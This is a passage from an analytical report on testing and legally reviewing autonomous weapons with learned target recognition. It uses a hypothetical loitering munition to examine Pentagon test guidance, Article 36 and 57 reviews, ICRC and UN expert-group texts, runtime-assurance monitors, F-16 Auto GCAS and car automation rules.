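The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems does little to fill this gap. It lists automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning, but leaves a fuller treatment of that method to later releases. It also defers the emerging issues in testing generative AI, and describes such testing as still in its infancy. A weapon that uses these methods must still pass the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, but its testers have no equivalent of the manual's detailed procedures.

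### What the guidebooks advise

That guidebook appeared in February 2025. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists it. In September 2025 the Pentagon added its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Both guidebooks mainly address developmental tests, and their advice is not binding. The autonomy guidebook describes itself as "not a directive".

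The autonomy guidebook lists "the ability to self-report problems the system cannot handle" among the things trustworthy systems need, which is very close to competence-boundary awareness. Its advice on testing this ability is less complete. For systems with a human "on the loop", testers should assess whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the human, and whether the human responds effectively. For systems with the human "out of the loop", which include a munition whose communications link is jammed, the advice covers reliable operation, accurate decisions and the commander's intent, but not anomaly detection. The guidebook separately recommends testing fail-safe mechanisms when an expected human is absent, which would cover a munition that requests help and receives no reply.

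#### Runtime assurance

The AI guidebook contains the most exact test in any of these documents of whether a system can detect the limits of its competence. The test applies to runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches from a learned model to a more dependable fallback when the model appears unreliable. Testers need to verify that the monitor can "reliably identify in real time" when the model is dependable and when it isn't, that the switch is timely, and that the fallback performs adequately. If the fallback is a person, they should look for problems with attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

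Version B of the munition would need this test, which could not be run on version A. But the advice applies only if the developer has chosen runtime assurance, and the guidebook warns that this design makes testing considerably more complicated. The autonomy guidebook presents runtime assurance largely as a way to keep trials safe, and says that defining the safety boundary and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

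#### Boundary testing

The autonomy guidebook describes boundary testing, which helps testers find the limits of a system's competence before fielding. Software searches a simulation for conditions near the system's limits or where its behavior changes rapidly, and testers then concentrate their real trials on those conditions. The simulation must be sufficiently representative, because the search cannot find a problem with snow if the simulation does not include snow.

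Even if the simulation includes snow, the boundary of the munition's competence may be hard to map. Engineers can predict from physics that an aircraft's behavior will change sharply near the speed of sound. The AI guidebook points out that in most cases no theory supports such predictions for a learned model, and that failures can be scattered throughout the range of conditions. For example, the munition might recognize vehicles in a light dusting and in deep snow but fail in patchy snow. Standard test designs estimate performance between the tested points, which tends to make learned models look more predictable than they are. The risk of missing such failures is a good reason to put a monitor on the munition even after thorough boundary testing.

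#### Certification by task

In task-based certification, testers approve a system for particular tasks as evidence accumulates, much as people gain qualifications during training. They could certify the munition for summer farmland but not for winter. The department could then use it sooner, and the mistake over the snow would be prevented if commanders followed the certificate. If snow fell after launch, the certificate wouldn't prevent the mistake unless the munition could check for snow itself.

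#### Calibrated trust

Both guidebooks also recommend calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a system about as much as its performance warrants. This differs from the calibration of a model's probabilities, but the two are connected. If the munition displays 0.95 for a harvester in the snow, an operator who has learned to trust its figures will probably trust this one. The AI guidebook mentions measures of trust calibration, automation bias (relying on a machine too much) and aversion to algorithms, but describes metrics for human-machine teams as still evolving.

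#### An optional analysis before flight tests

The autonomy guidebook describes how a team analyzed hazards before the flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The team examined how each control action could cause harm if it was taken, omitted or badly timed. The aircraft had already gone through the mandated airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between human and machine and inadequate protection against leaving the flight envelope. These findings led to 49 changes to the test procedures. This single case doesn't show how often such an analysis helps, but it suggests that required reviews can miss the kind of problem a weapon faces at the limits of its competence.

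### Monitoring and retesting after fielding

Many of the worst failures are very rare, and the autonomy guidebook acknowledges that complete testing before fielding is often impossible. It recommends continuous monitoring after fielding, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and red teams that try to make the system fail.

The Department of Defense manual requires the test strategy to include a plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. The program manager must also set the criteria that will trigger new tests after fielding. The manual mentions new sensors, new data and changing threats as reasons to evaluate a system again, but it gives no threshold, such as a limit on how far incoming pictures may differ from the training pictures.

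The munition's first winter should trigger new tests, but it will do so only if somebody listed season or ground cover among the criteria, or if an analyst notices the change later. Noticing it later is difficult with a loitering munition, because an attack destroys the aircraft and any recordings it hasn't transmitted, and a jammed radio link prevents transmission. A strike on a harvester may therefore leave very little evidence of what went wrong.

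Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the Department of Defense autonomy guidebook, is more specific about changes to a weapon's software. Testers must check that a change has not degraded critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state, such as a search or attack mode, must undergo additional testing as the operational test office directs. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which sets out how the weapon moves between states, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

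These rules could give a developer with a deadline a reason to retrain the recognition model of a weapon already in service rather than add competence-boundary awareness. Retraining the model on winter pictures may leave the munition's operating states unchanged. A new mode that defers over unfamiliar ground adds a state and new transitions, so it could require much more testing. The extra testing is justified because a faulty deferral mode could make the munition break off from real targets.

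### Fewer testers and faster fielding

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff before the order. Hegseth wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hurt the department's ability to deploy the best systems rapidly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

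The department has since pushed for speed. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) set up Swarm Forge, a competition to "iteratively discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting with and against AI. The department also put its Chief Digital and AI Office in charge of "eliminating blockers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. Blockers are policies or other barriers to experimenting with AI-enabled systems and fielding them, so a requirement for winter trials might well count as one.

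A reasonable argument for this approach is that a munition that works in summer could help troops months before a winter version is ready. Early use also reveals conditions that developers hadn't thought to test. But someone then has to study the missions, notice new conditions such as snow, and run new trials. The office that oversees operational testing has lost many of the people who could check that this happens.

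The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO reports that the test office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Positions in the area that covers land warfare dropped from 19 to 5. The test office also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. That still left nearly four programs per civilian position, up from about three.

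Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said the loss of expertise made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A munition's inability to recognize snow could easily be one such shortfall, because an official who doesn't know machine learning may accept a high accuracy score without asking what the munition does when it is wrong.

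Some of the staff also feared that the military departments could avoid certain test requirements by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. The manual applies on every acquisition route, but under it the office reviews and approves test plans only for programs on the oversight list. If the munition isn't on that list, the department that wants to field it has much more say over whether the tests were good enough. Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warned that they could also remove critical independent oversight.

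The same office wrote Manual 5000.101 and is responsible for extending it to reinforcement learning and generative AI. In June 2026, the office was still analyzing its workforce and workload in response to an inquiry from Congress.

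## What legal reviews, allied policies and UN talks require

The legal review is the only one of the three checks the munition has to pass that rests on a treaty, and that treaty covers most of the world's armed forces. If the law of war required a weapon to recognize the limits of its competence, a lawyer could reject the munition for lacking that ability, even if the Pentagon's directive and manuals omit the requirement.

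### Article 36 and the US equivalent

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts, requires states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of one, a state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. More than 170 states have joined, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not.

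The article leaves the procedure to each state. No outside body checks the reviews, and states need not publish them, so British and German lawyers could reach opposite findings about the same munition without anyone else knowing.

The Pentagon first ordered legal reviews of its weapons in 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Under its *Law of War Manual*, reviewers ask whether a weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that a specific rule bans. Only the second question poses even a slight problem for the munition. The manual calls a weapon inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could use it in line with distinction (attacking only combatants and military objectives) and proportionality (not causing excessive civilian harm). The munition passes because commanders could lawfully use it in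 an empty summer desert.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, applies a stricter standard in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC considers a weapon indiscriminate by nature unless armed forces can use it lawfully in "all of the normal or expected circumstances".

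### Circumstances nobody expected

Legal reviewers have long had a limited job because they focus on a weapon's normal or expected use. Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, states need not foresee every possible misuse of a weapon. Because a soldier can aim any rifle at a civilian, counting such misuse would rule out every rifle.

A commander who launches the munition over snow in good faith isn't misusing it, though. Whether snow counts as expected should depend on where the armed force plans to fight, rather than on whether its engineers listed it. An army preparing for war in northern Europe expects snow, so its lawyers should ask for winter test results and, if there are none, approve the munition only for other seasons. The words "some or all" in Article 36 leave room for that kind of partial approval.

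Reviewing a weapon's expected use only helps with conditions that a lawyer can think of. A reviewer cannot assess how the munition will respond to a harvester that goes on sale next year. A weapon's ability to recognize the limits of its competence is most useful in such cases, so a standard based on expected use seems unlikely to require it.

A lawyer could still argue that meeting unfamiliar objects is a normal circumstance of use, since a learned recognition model can be expected to encounter some in its first year of war, even if nobody can list them in advance. The reviewer could then ask what the munition does when this happens. This seems the most promising way to bring the ability to recognize the limits of competence under Article 36. But the article doesn't require reviewers to ask, and a developer could answer that the munition will fly only where its mistakes cannot harm civilians.

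According to the ICRC, states must also conduct a new review when they modify a weapon in a way that changes its function or effects. Retraining the recognition model on winter pictures would change how the munition selects targets, so the munition would need a new review, just as it would if a mode that defers were added. Retraining is therefore not a shortcut here, although it may be one under the US test rules.

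### The duty to call off an attack

The rules on attacks offer another possible basis for such a requirement. Article 48 of the protocol requires parties to a conflict to distinguish between civilian objects and military objectives at all times, and Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC considers this duty part of customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol.

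The munition might mistake a harvester for an armored vehicle after circling for half an hour with its radio jammed. A pilot might spot the mistake and would then have to break off the attack, but here no person sees the image. To preserve the protection that Article 57 gives the farmer, either the munition must detect that something is wrong, or the commander must have confined its use so that this kind of mistake can't arise, for instance by sending it where there are no civilian vehicles. Otherwise, the attack lacks a safeguard that the law assumes.

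The wording of Article 57 gives this argument some support. The ICRC notes that some precautions are addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase from Article 57(2)(a). Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who must comply, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol applies it primarily to those who carry out the attack. After launch, the munition carries out the attack without them.

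How long the duty to suspend an attack lasts depends on when the attack begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, in which case the duty lasts for the munition's whole flight of up to forty minutes. If the attack began only when the munition selected a vehicle, the duty might last a few seconds. The ICRC acknowledges that views on this differ.

The weakness of this duty is that it applies only once a problem "becomes apparent". A commander whose radio link is dead cannot see the problem, and a model that gives the harvester a score of 0.95 has not detected one. On a literal reading, the duty never arises, so the commander of a weapon that fails to detect its own error would escape an obligation that binds a pilot.

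Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, and few lawyers would say that every shell must be able to detect a school bus. An artillery crew complies with the law by checking the target before firing. However, a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place that a person chose, whereas the autonomous munition may choose its target more than half an hour after anyone last looked at the ground. Checks before launch can therefore be enough, but they have to cover much more when the weapon picks the target.

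### Duties of people, not machines

Governments often reply that the law of war binds people. The *Rolling text* (2025), the running draft of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), says the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes the same position. On this view, the munition cannot breach Article 57, so the only question is whether the commander did.

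This is correct, so a monitor cannot perform the commander's legal duty. The ICRC agrees that a technical feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse, does not by itself amount to taking all feasible precautions.

A duty that binds people can still determine what equipment they need. The ICRC reasons that because users must be able to fulfill their duty to suspend attacks, designers must let them monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time. For weapons that don't allow this, the ICRC wants a mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralization, and a backup that disables the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. Neither mechanism has to respond to unfamiliar ground. A timer that disarmed the munition after forty minutes might satisfy the ICRC on this point, but it wouldn't stop the munition from striking a harvester after thirty.

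Attackers must also take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a commander from a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The commander may sometimes have to choose a weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not. The same reasoning would favor a munition with a good monitor. If an army had both versions from the invented winter trial, a commander attacking near farms would need a good reason to choose the retrained version over the one that deferred.

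What is feasible depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations. A commander might have a military reason not to choose the version with the monitor, because it deferred more than half the time. If the army never bought that version, the commander cannot choose it. The duty to choose carefully therefore puts only indirect pressure on developers to build a monitor.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not ensure compliance with Article 57. An armored vehicle whose crew is surrendering may look just like the vehicles in the training set, in which case the detector would not raise an alert, even though the law protects the crew. Designers would have to build and test the ability to recognize surrender separately.

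### Confining the weapon instead

The ICRC mainly emphasizes confining the weapon's use. When commanders activate an autonomous weapon, they must assess every strike it might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. They must account for all reasonably foreseeable changes and understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy deception might affect the weapon's sensors and algorithms. Snow in January is reasonably foreseeable in much of the world, so a commander could not ignore it just because it was missing from the approval papers.

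In an ICRC example that closely resembles the case of the harvesters, a commander activates a weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The ICRC calls this an indiscriminate attack, and it says the same of activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. A commander with farm machinery in the box and no winter test results would lack that knowledge.

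The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to situations without civilians or civilian objects. It would also limit how long each weapon operates, over what area, and how many targets it can attack. If these limits hold, the snow can at worst cause the munition to miss its target or hit a decoy. Hitting a decoy is a failure for the commander, but it normally breaks no rule that protects civilians.

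Restricting the type of target gives only limited protection against misidentification. The commander in the example already meant to attack only armored vehicles, and the harvester is at risk because the model mistakes it for one. The ICRC argues that objects that are military by nature are usually easier to tell apart from civilian ones, as with a submarine and a merchant ship, but the snow may have made that distinction harder for the munition.

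Confining the weapon to an area without civilians works better, as long as civilians stay out. The ICRC warns of a significant risk that changes after activation will invalidate the commander's earlier judgments, especially in or near populated areas. If a farmer drives into the area ten minutes after launch, the farmer's safety again depends on a person or machine detecting the problem.

Article 57 therefore does not require every autonomous weapon to recognize the limits of its competence. A state can comply by using weapons only where their mistakes won't harm civilians, or by keeping a person able to stop the weapons. A state has the strongest legal need for this ability if it rejects the ICRC's strict limits and wants to send munitions over farmland without a radio link.

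### Unpredictable weapons

The ICRC has urged states since 2015 to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, and the first recommendation in ICRC (2022) concerns unpredictable weapons. It now says a treaty should ban weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Users would need to be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". The ICRC says weapons that use machine learning, for example, are likely to fail this test, and it is especially concerned about models that keep learning after launch.

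The munition's model does not change in flight, but a fixed model can still be unpredictable in untested conditions. The ICRC's proposed ban could therefore cover using the munition over snow.

A monitor could make a legal difference here. If it reliably makes the munition break off over unfamiliar ground, the commander can predict that there will be no attack without having to predict how the model would classify each harvester. This is probably the best legal argument for competence-boundary awareness, but it depends entirely on the monitor's reliability. If the monitor is untested, nobody can predict its behavior either.

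*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, distinguishes a system's technical predictability from its operational predictability. A machine can perform consistently in tests and still be hard to predict in use, because nobody knows exactly what it will encounter. His *Known Unknowns* (2021) adds that battlefields will always be more varied than the data developers use to build and check a system. That supports the idea that reviewers should expect unfamiliar conditions, even if they can't name them.

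Reviewers also need evidence of how a weapon will perform. Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined Article 36 reviews in 2017 and found that autonomy made it harder to test a weapon's reliability and predictability. There may be no good method, for example, for a lawyer to find out what the munition does over snow.

In a 2023 article, Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders proposed changing how states review autonomous weapons. A traditional review looks mainly at whether the weapon is lawful in itself and leaves targeting rules to the people who use it. Under their functional approach, reviewers also examine each task a state hands to the machine against the law governing that task. If a state relied on the munition to identify military vehicles and to break off when unsure, reviewers would have to assess both functions.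 If the state relied on an operator with a video link, they would need to consider what the operator could see and how quickly the operator could intervene. Reviewers would therefore have to assess competence-boundary awareness, but only where a state chose to depend on it.

In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argued that a lack of transparency can make the use of a system unlawful when it prevents the commander from foreseeing the effects. A warning before launch that the munition had been trained only in summer conditions would help, as would a monitor that reported the snow to the commander during the flight, if the radio worked.

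### British and NATO policies and the 2023 declaration

NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI contain a near copy of the Pentagon's "governable" principle. Under governability, AI applications should allow for appropriate interaction between people and machines, the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", and steps such as disengagement or deactivation when a system behaves in unintended ways. The wording has the same gap as the US version, because a person rather than the system could do the detecting.

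The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is weaker. It says states should implement appropriate safeguards against failures, "such as" the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences. Because detection is only an example, a state could choose other safeguards and still honor the declaration. Like the Pentagon's "reliable" principle, the declaration also calls for well-defined uses and testing within them.

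Britain published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI in defense, in November 2024 to put into practice five ethical principles that the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. The reliability principle requires systems to perform within acceptable parameters and requires those parameters to be regularly reviewed and tested, particularly when systems learn or are deployed "in new contexts". A first winter is a new context for the munition, but the principle can protect the farmer only if someone recognizes the change before launch.

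The 2022 British policy calls for context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this could mean real-time supervision by a person, or control through parameters that people set in advance, which confine the weapon. The policy doesn't offer a machine's recognition of its own limits as a third option.

Neither the NATO principle nor the 2023 declaration specifically requires a system to pass a decision back to an operator. The terminate-or-ask clause in the US directive is more exact on this point.

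### The UN expert group's text

The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

In its December 2025 text, the group provisionally agreed to a ban on using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances of use. Such a ban could stop a commander from launching the munition over snow without winter data. But as in the ICRC's account of existing law, it is the people using the weapon who must be able to anticipate its effects.

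The same text calls on states to ensure they can deactivate autonomous weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons can destroy, deactivate or neutralize themselves. Because of the "and/or", a munition with a jammed radio could comply if it had a self-destruct timer. The text does not require unfamiliar conditions to trigger the mechanism. In a working paper for the group, ICRC (2019) noted that civilian industry standards for robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set stringent requirements for supervision and deactivation, or for a fail-safe.

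One clause says states should ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. This would sensibly stop the munition from learning about snow in flight, since nobody could test the result before it attacked. But the clause might also seem to hinder competence-boundary awareness, because if the munition detected unfamiliar ground and shrank its own search area, someone could call that a change to the mission. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record in September 2026 that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person has already authorized. On that understanding, a commander could approve this fallback before launch, and the munition could then use it without further approval.

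#### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

An earlier draft called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The December text dropped the phrase, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) called for its return. By July 2026 the draft again included the four qualities, now in a requirement on how the weapons operate and function. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes that draft and urges states to keep the requirement. The July draft also called for testing in realistic and "variable" operational environments, which gives testers a better reason to fly the munition over snow than anything else in the UN drafts.

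The Chair revised the draft again on 3 September, telling delegates that some states did not see terms in this part of the text as agreed legal language, according to a transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The revision added clarifications and replaced a call for states to ensure that people understand a system with a call for people to be able to understand it. The new wording is easier to promise, and probably easier to satisfy by providing a manual, even if nobody in the field has read it.

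#### Which weapons the text covers

The UN text and the US directive also differ over which weapons count as autonomous. The Pentagon looks at how it intends a weapon to operate, whereas the UN Chair told delegates that what matters is what a system "is capable of doing". A drone that could carry out a whole attack alone might fall under the UN text even if its owner always planned for an operator to approve each target. Like the Pentagon's glossary, the Chair distinguished a particular formation from a class of targets, so the munition in the example would count as autonomous under either approach.

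The group adopted its final report in September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report among the meeting's documents. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described the report as heavily watered down. Türkiye had said beforehand that it would join the consensus only on the understanding that the group's elements created no new legal obligations.

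| Text | Detect? | Defer or stop? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Articles 36 and 57 | No explicit duty to detect | Cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it is unlawful | Yes, for states that have joined |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Disengage or deactivate, with no specific duty to ask an operator | No, a political commitment |
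| Political Declaration, 2023 | Same ability, as an example of a safeguard | Disengage or deactivate, also as an example | No |
| British reliability principle, applied through JSP 936 | Review and test performance in new contexts | No deferral rule in the principle | Inside the Ministry of Defence, as policy |
| UN expert group, December 2025 text | Users must be able to anticipate effects | Timely deactivation and/or self-destruction or similar | No |

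### What the November 2026 conference decided

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) linked the expert group's work to "future negotiations". States could have started those negotiations at the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, but the conference ended on the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether it would be legally binding.

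Løvold reports that a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that a dozen states wanted it within a year. Over the last two days, those states gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they had been removed by 3:30.

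Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. If so, the case for requiring a weapon to recognize its limits must rest on Article 36, Article 57 and the rules against indiscriminate attacks, all of which leave room for disagreement. A treaty like the December text would have added clearer duties to limit, test and deactivate autonomous weapons, but it would not have required the munition itself to detect the snow.

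Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to look outside the convention. States did this for anti-personnel mines, which most of them banned in a separate 1997 treaty that neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

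## Setting operating limits and monitoring them

Most rules on autonomous weapons depend on people to keep a weapon within the conditions in which it works. Onboard software can do part of that job by checking instrument readings against the written operating limits and triggering a fallback when a reading crosses a limit. This is the simplest form of competence-boundary awareness, and it needs no machine learning.

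### Five limits for the munition

Suppose the developer sets these limits for the loitering munition while it searches for targets. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Condition | Limit | Instrument | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The ten-by-ten-kilometer box | Satellite navigation receiver | Turn back into the box |
| Flight time | Forty minutes | Clock | Fly to an empty disposal site and disarm |
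| Visibility | At least three kilometers | Camera, using landmarks at known distances | Loiter, then break off if the air doesn't clear |
| Height above ground | 300 to 600 meters | Laser altimeter | Climb or descend |
| Navigation quality | Position error below 50 meters | Satellite receiver, checked against motion sensors | Stop searching and fly to the disposal site by motion sensors |

Operating limits should be based on trials. To set the upper height limit, for example, testers fly the munition at increasing heights and record how often the recognition model makes mistakes. At twice the height, a vehicle spans about half as many pixels, so it is harder to recognize. The engineers set the limit a little below the height at which the error rate exceeds the required standard.

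The monitor has to act before the munition reaches a limit. At 30 meters per second, with one second to react and a turning radius of about 160 meters, the munition needs about 190 meters to turn away from the edge of the box, plus an allowance for position error. If that error is ten meters, the total is 200 meters, which leaves 92 of the 100 square kilometers for searching. If jamming increased the error to a kilometer, the munition would have to stay almost 1.2 kilometers from the edge and could search only 58 square kilometers. Without a limit on position error, the munition might leave the box while its software still showed it inside.

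The time limit needs a similar margin. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete engagements within their timeframe, so if a dive takes twenty seconds, the last one must begin at least twenty seconds before the forty minutes are up.

Visibility is harder to measure. A small munition probably won't carry a dedicated sensor, but software can estimate haze from how clearly a barn at a known distance stands out from the field around it. The estimate depends on an assumed contrast between barn and field in clear air. Snow changes that contrast, so the estimate can be wrong if the designers didn't account for snow.

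### Runtime assurance

Such a monitor is the core of runtime assurance, the design that the Pentagon's AI guidebook tells testers how to check. The main controller, often a neural network, is untrusted, meaning that nobody has fully verified it. The same cycle repeats throughout the flight:

1. The untrusted controller proposes an action, such as a turn or a dive.
2. A trusted monitor reads the instruments and predicts where that action would take the system.
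3. The monitor compares the prediction with a switching condition, such as "less than 200 meters from the edge of the box".
4. If the prediction meets the condition, a simple backup controller takes over and flies a maneuver that engineers have verified in advance. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

The switching condition is the difficult part. It must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch controllers and complete the recovery. If the monitor waits for an actual breach, it may be too late for any maneuver to prevent the harm. If it switches too early, it keeps interrupting a controller that is performing well.

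The standards body ASTM turned this design into a template for civil aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21. It calls the untrusted part the complex function and the backup the recovery function. The safety monitor disengages the complex function if that function is not operating correctly or is "driving the system to an unsafe state" (ASTM, 2021). The standard offers this as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which developers show before flight that the function itself meets its safety requirements.

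Runtime assurance is attractive for machine learning because nobody can verify a large neural network by reading its weights, but engineers can check a monitor made of a few dozen rules line by line. They then have to show that the monitor and the backup are reliable, instead of the network. NASA guidance warns that a runtime assurance scheme must itself be trusted before deployment.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" that works with any algorithm meeting its interface requirements. It also lists security as a benefit, because the wrapper can verify commands and counter corrupted code.

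In the munition, the wrapper would sit between the recognition model and the controls. When the model proposes a dive, the monitor would block it unless the munition would hit inside the box and within its forty minutes, and its camera and navigation are good enough. But if the model mistakes a harvester for an armored vehicle and every check passes, the dive would go ahead.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

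The US Air Force has had a system of this kind in service since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a description by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system.

The untrusted controller here is the pilot. The software predicts the aircraft's path from its altitude and satellite-derived position, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the recovery starts when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system first prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot doesn't, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then returns control.

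Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. Within seconds, the jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. The student would have died in less than four seconds had the jet's software not pulled it out of the dive. The software needed only the aircraft's path and the height of the ground to do this, and did not have to detect that the student had passed out.

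In flight tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative of real use, testers could be 95 percent confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.2 percent of cases. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft in service, while Lockheed Martin reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These counts leave out crashes it failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries, so they don't give a success rate. Other buyers still found them persuasive. Israel is getting the system for its F-16s at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

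The designers ranked the system's requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots have to fly low and maneuver hard, and a system that repeatedly took control from them would be dangerous or useless. A munition's designers could reasonably choose a different order. Because nobody is aboard and an unnecessary break-off usually wastes only a mission or a munition, they could set it to break off earlier.

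The boundary Auto GCAS monitors is also unusually easy to work with, because terrain is fixed and mapped, and much the same maneuver gets an aircraft away from almost any of it. An autonomous weapon has none of these advantages when it must avoid harming civilians in a field.

### Limits that no instrument can read

The commander would like to add two more limits, that no civilians are present and that the munition attacks only vehicles of the approved type. The clock, altimeter and navigation receiver can't check either limit, so the munition has to infer from camera images whether both are met. The recognition model that does this is the same component the monitor is supposed to check. If the model labels a harvester as an armored vehicle, a monitor that relies on that label will wrongly find the munition within its limits.

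The developer could add a second sensor, such as a radar that measures the vehicle's length, but some harvesters are about as long as some armored vehicles. A separate model trained to find people would also help, but it would have its own competence boundary, as would a learned detector of unfamiliar images. An analyst could also study drone footage before launch and confirm that the box is empty, but that confirmation becomes less reliable with every minute of the flight.

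Even when instruments can measure the relevant conditions, limits are difficult to set because the conditions interact. A height of 600 meters may be fine in clear air but too high in haze. Testing every combination of five conditions at five levels each would take 3,125 trials. Adding three levels of snow cover (none, patchy and full) would raise the total to 9,375. This helps explain the Department of Defense guidebook's warning that the safety boundary is hard to define. Engineers usually simplify by giving each condition its own fixed limit. If those limits are cautious enough to be safe in combination, they also exclude many situations in which the munition would have worked.

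### What carmakers have to prove

Carmakers must already build this kind of boundary awareness into some cars to get them approved. *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else. The rule took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020). It originally capped speed at 60 kilometers per hour, and a later amendment raised the cap to 130.

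Under the regulation, a car must "recognise all situations" that require it to hand the driving over to a person. No military document discussed so far contains such a direct requirement. The system may start only if, among other conditions:

- the driver is belted in and available to take over
- the system has passed its self-check, and the data recorder works
- the weather and the road allow automated driving
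- the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic

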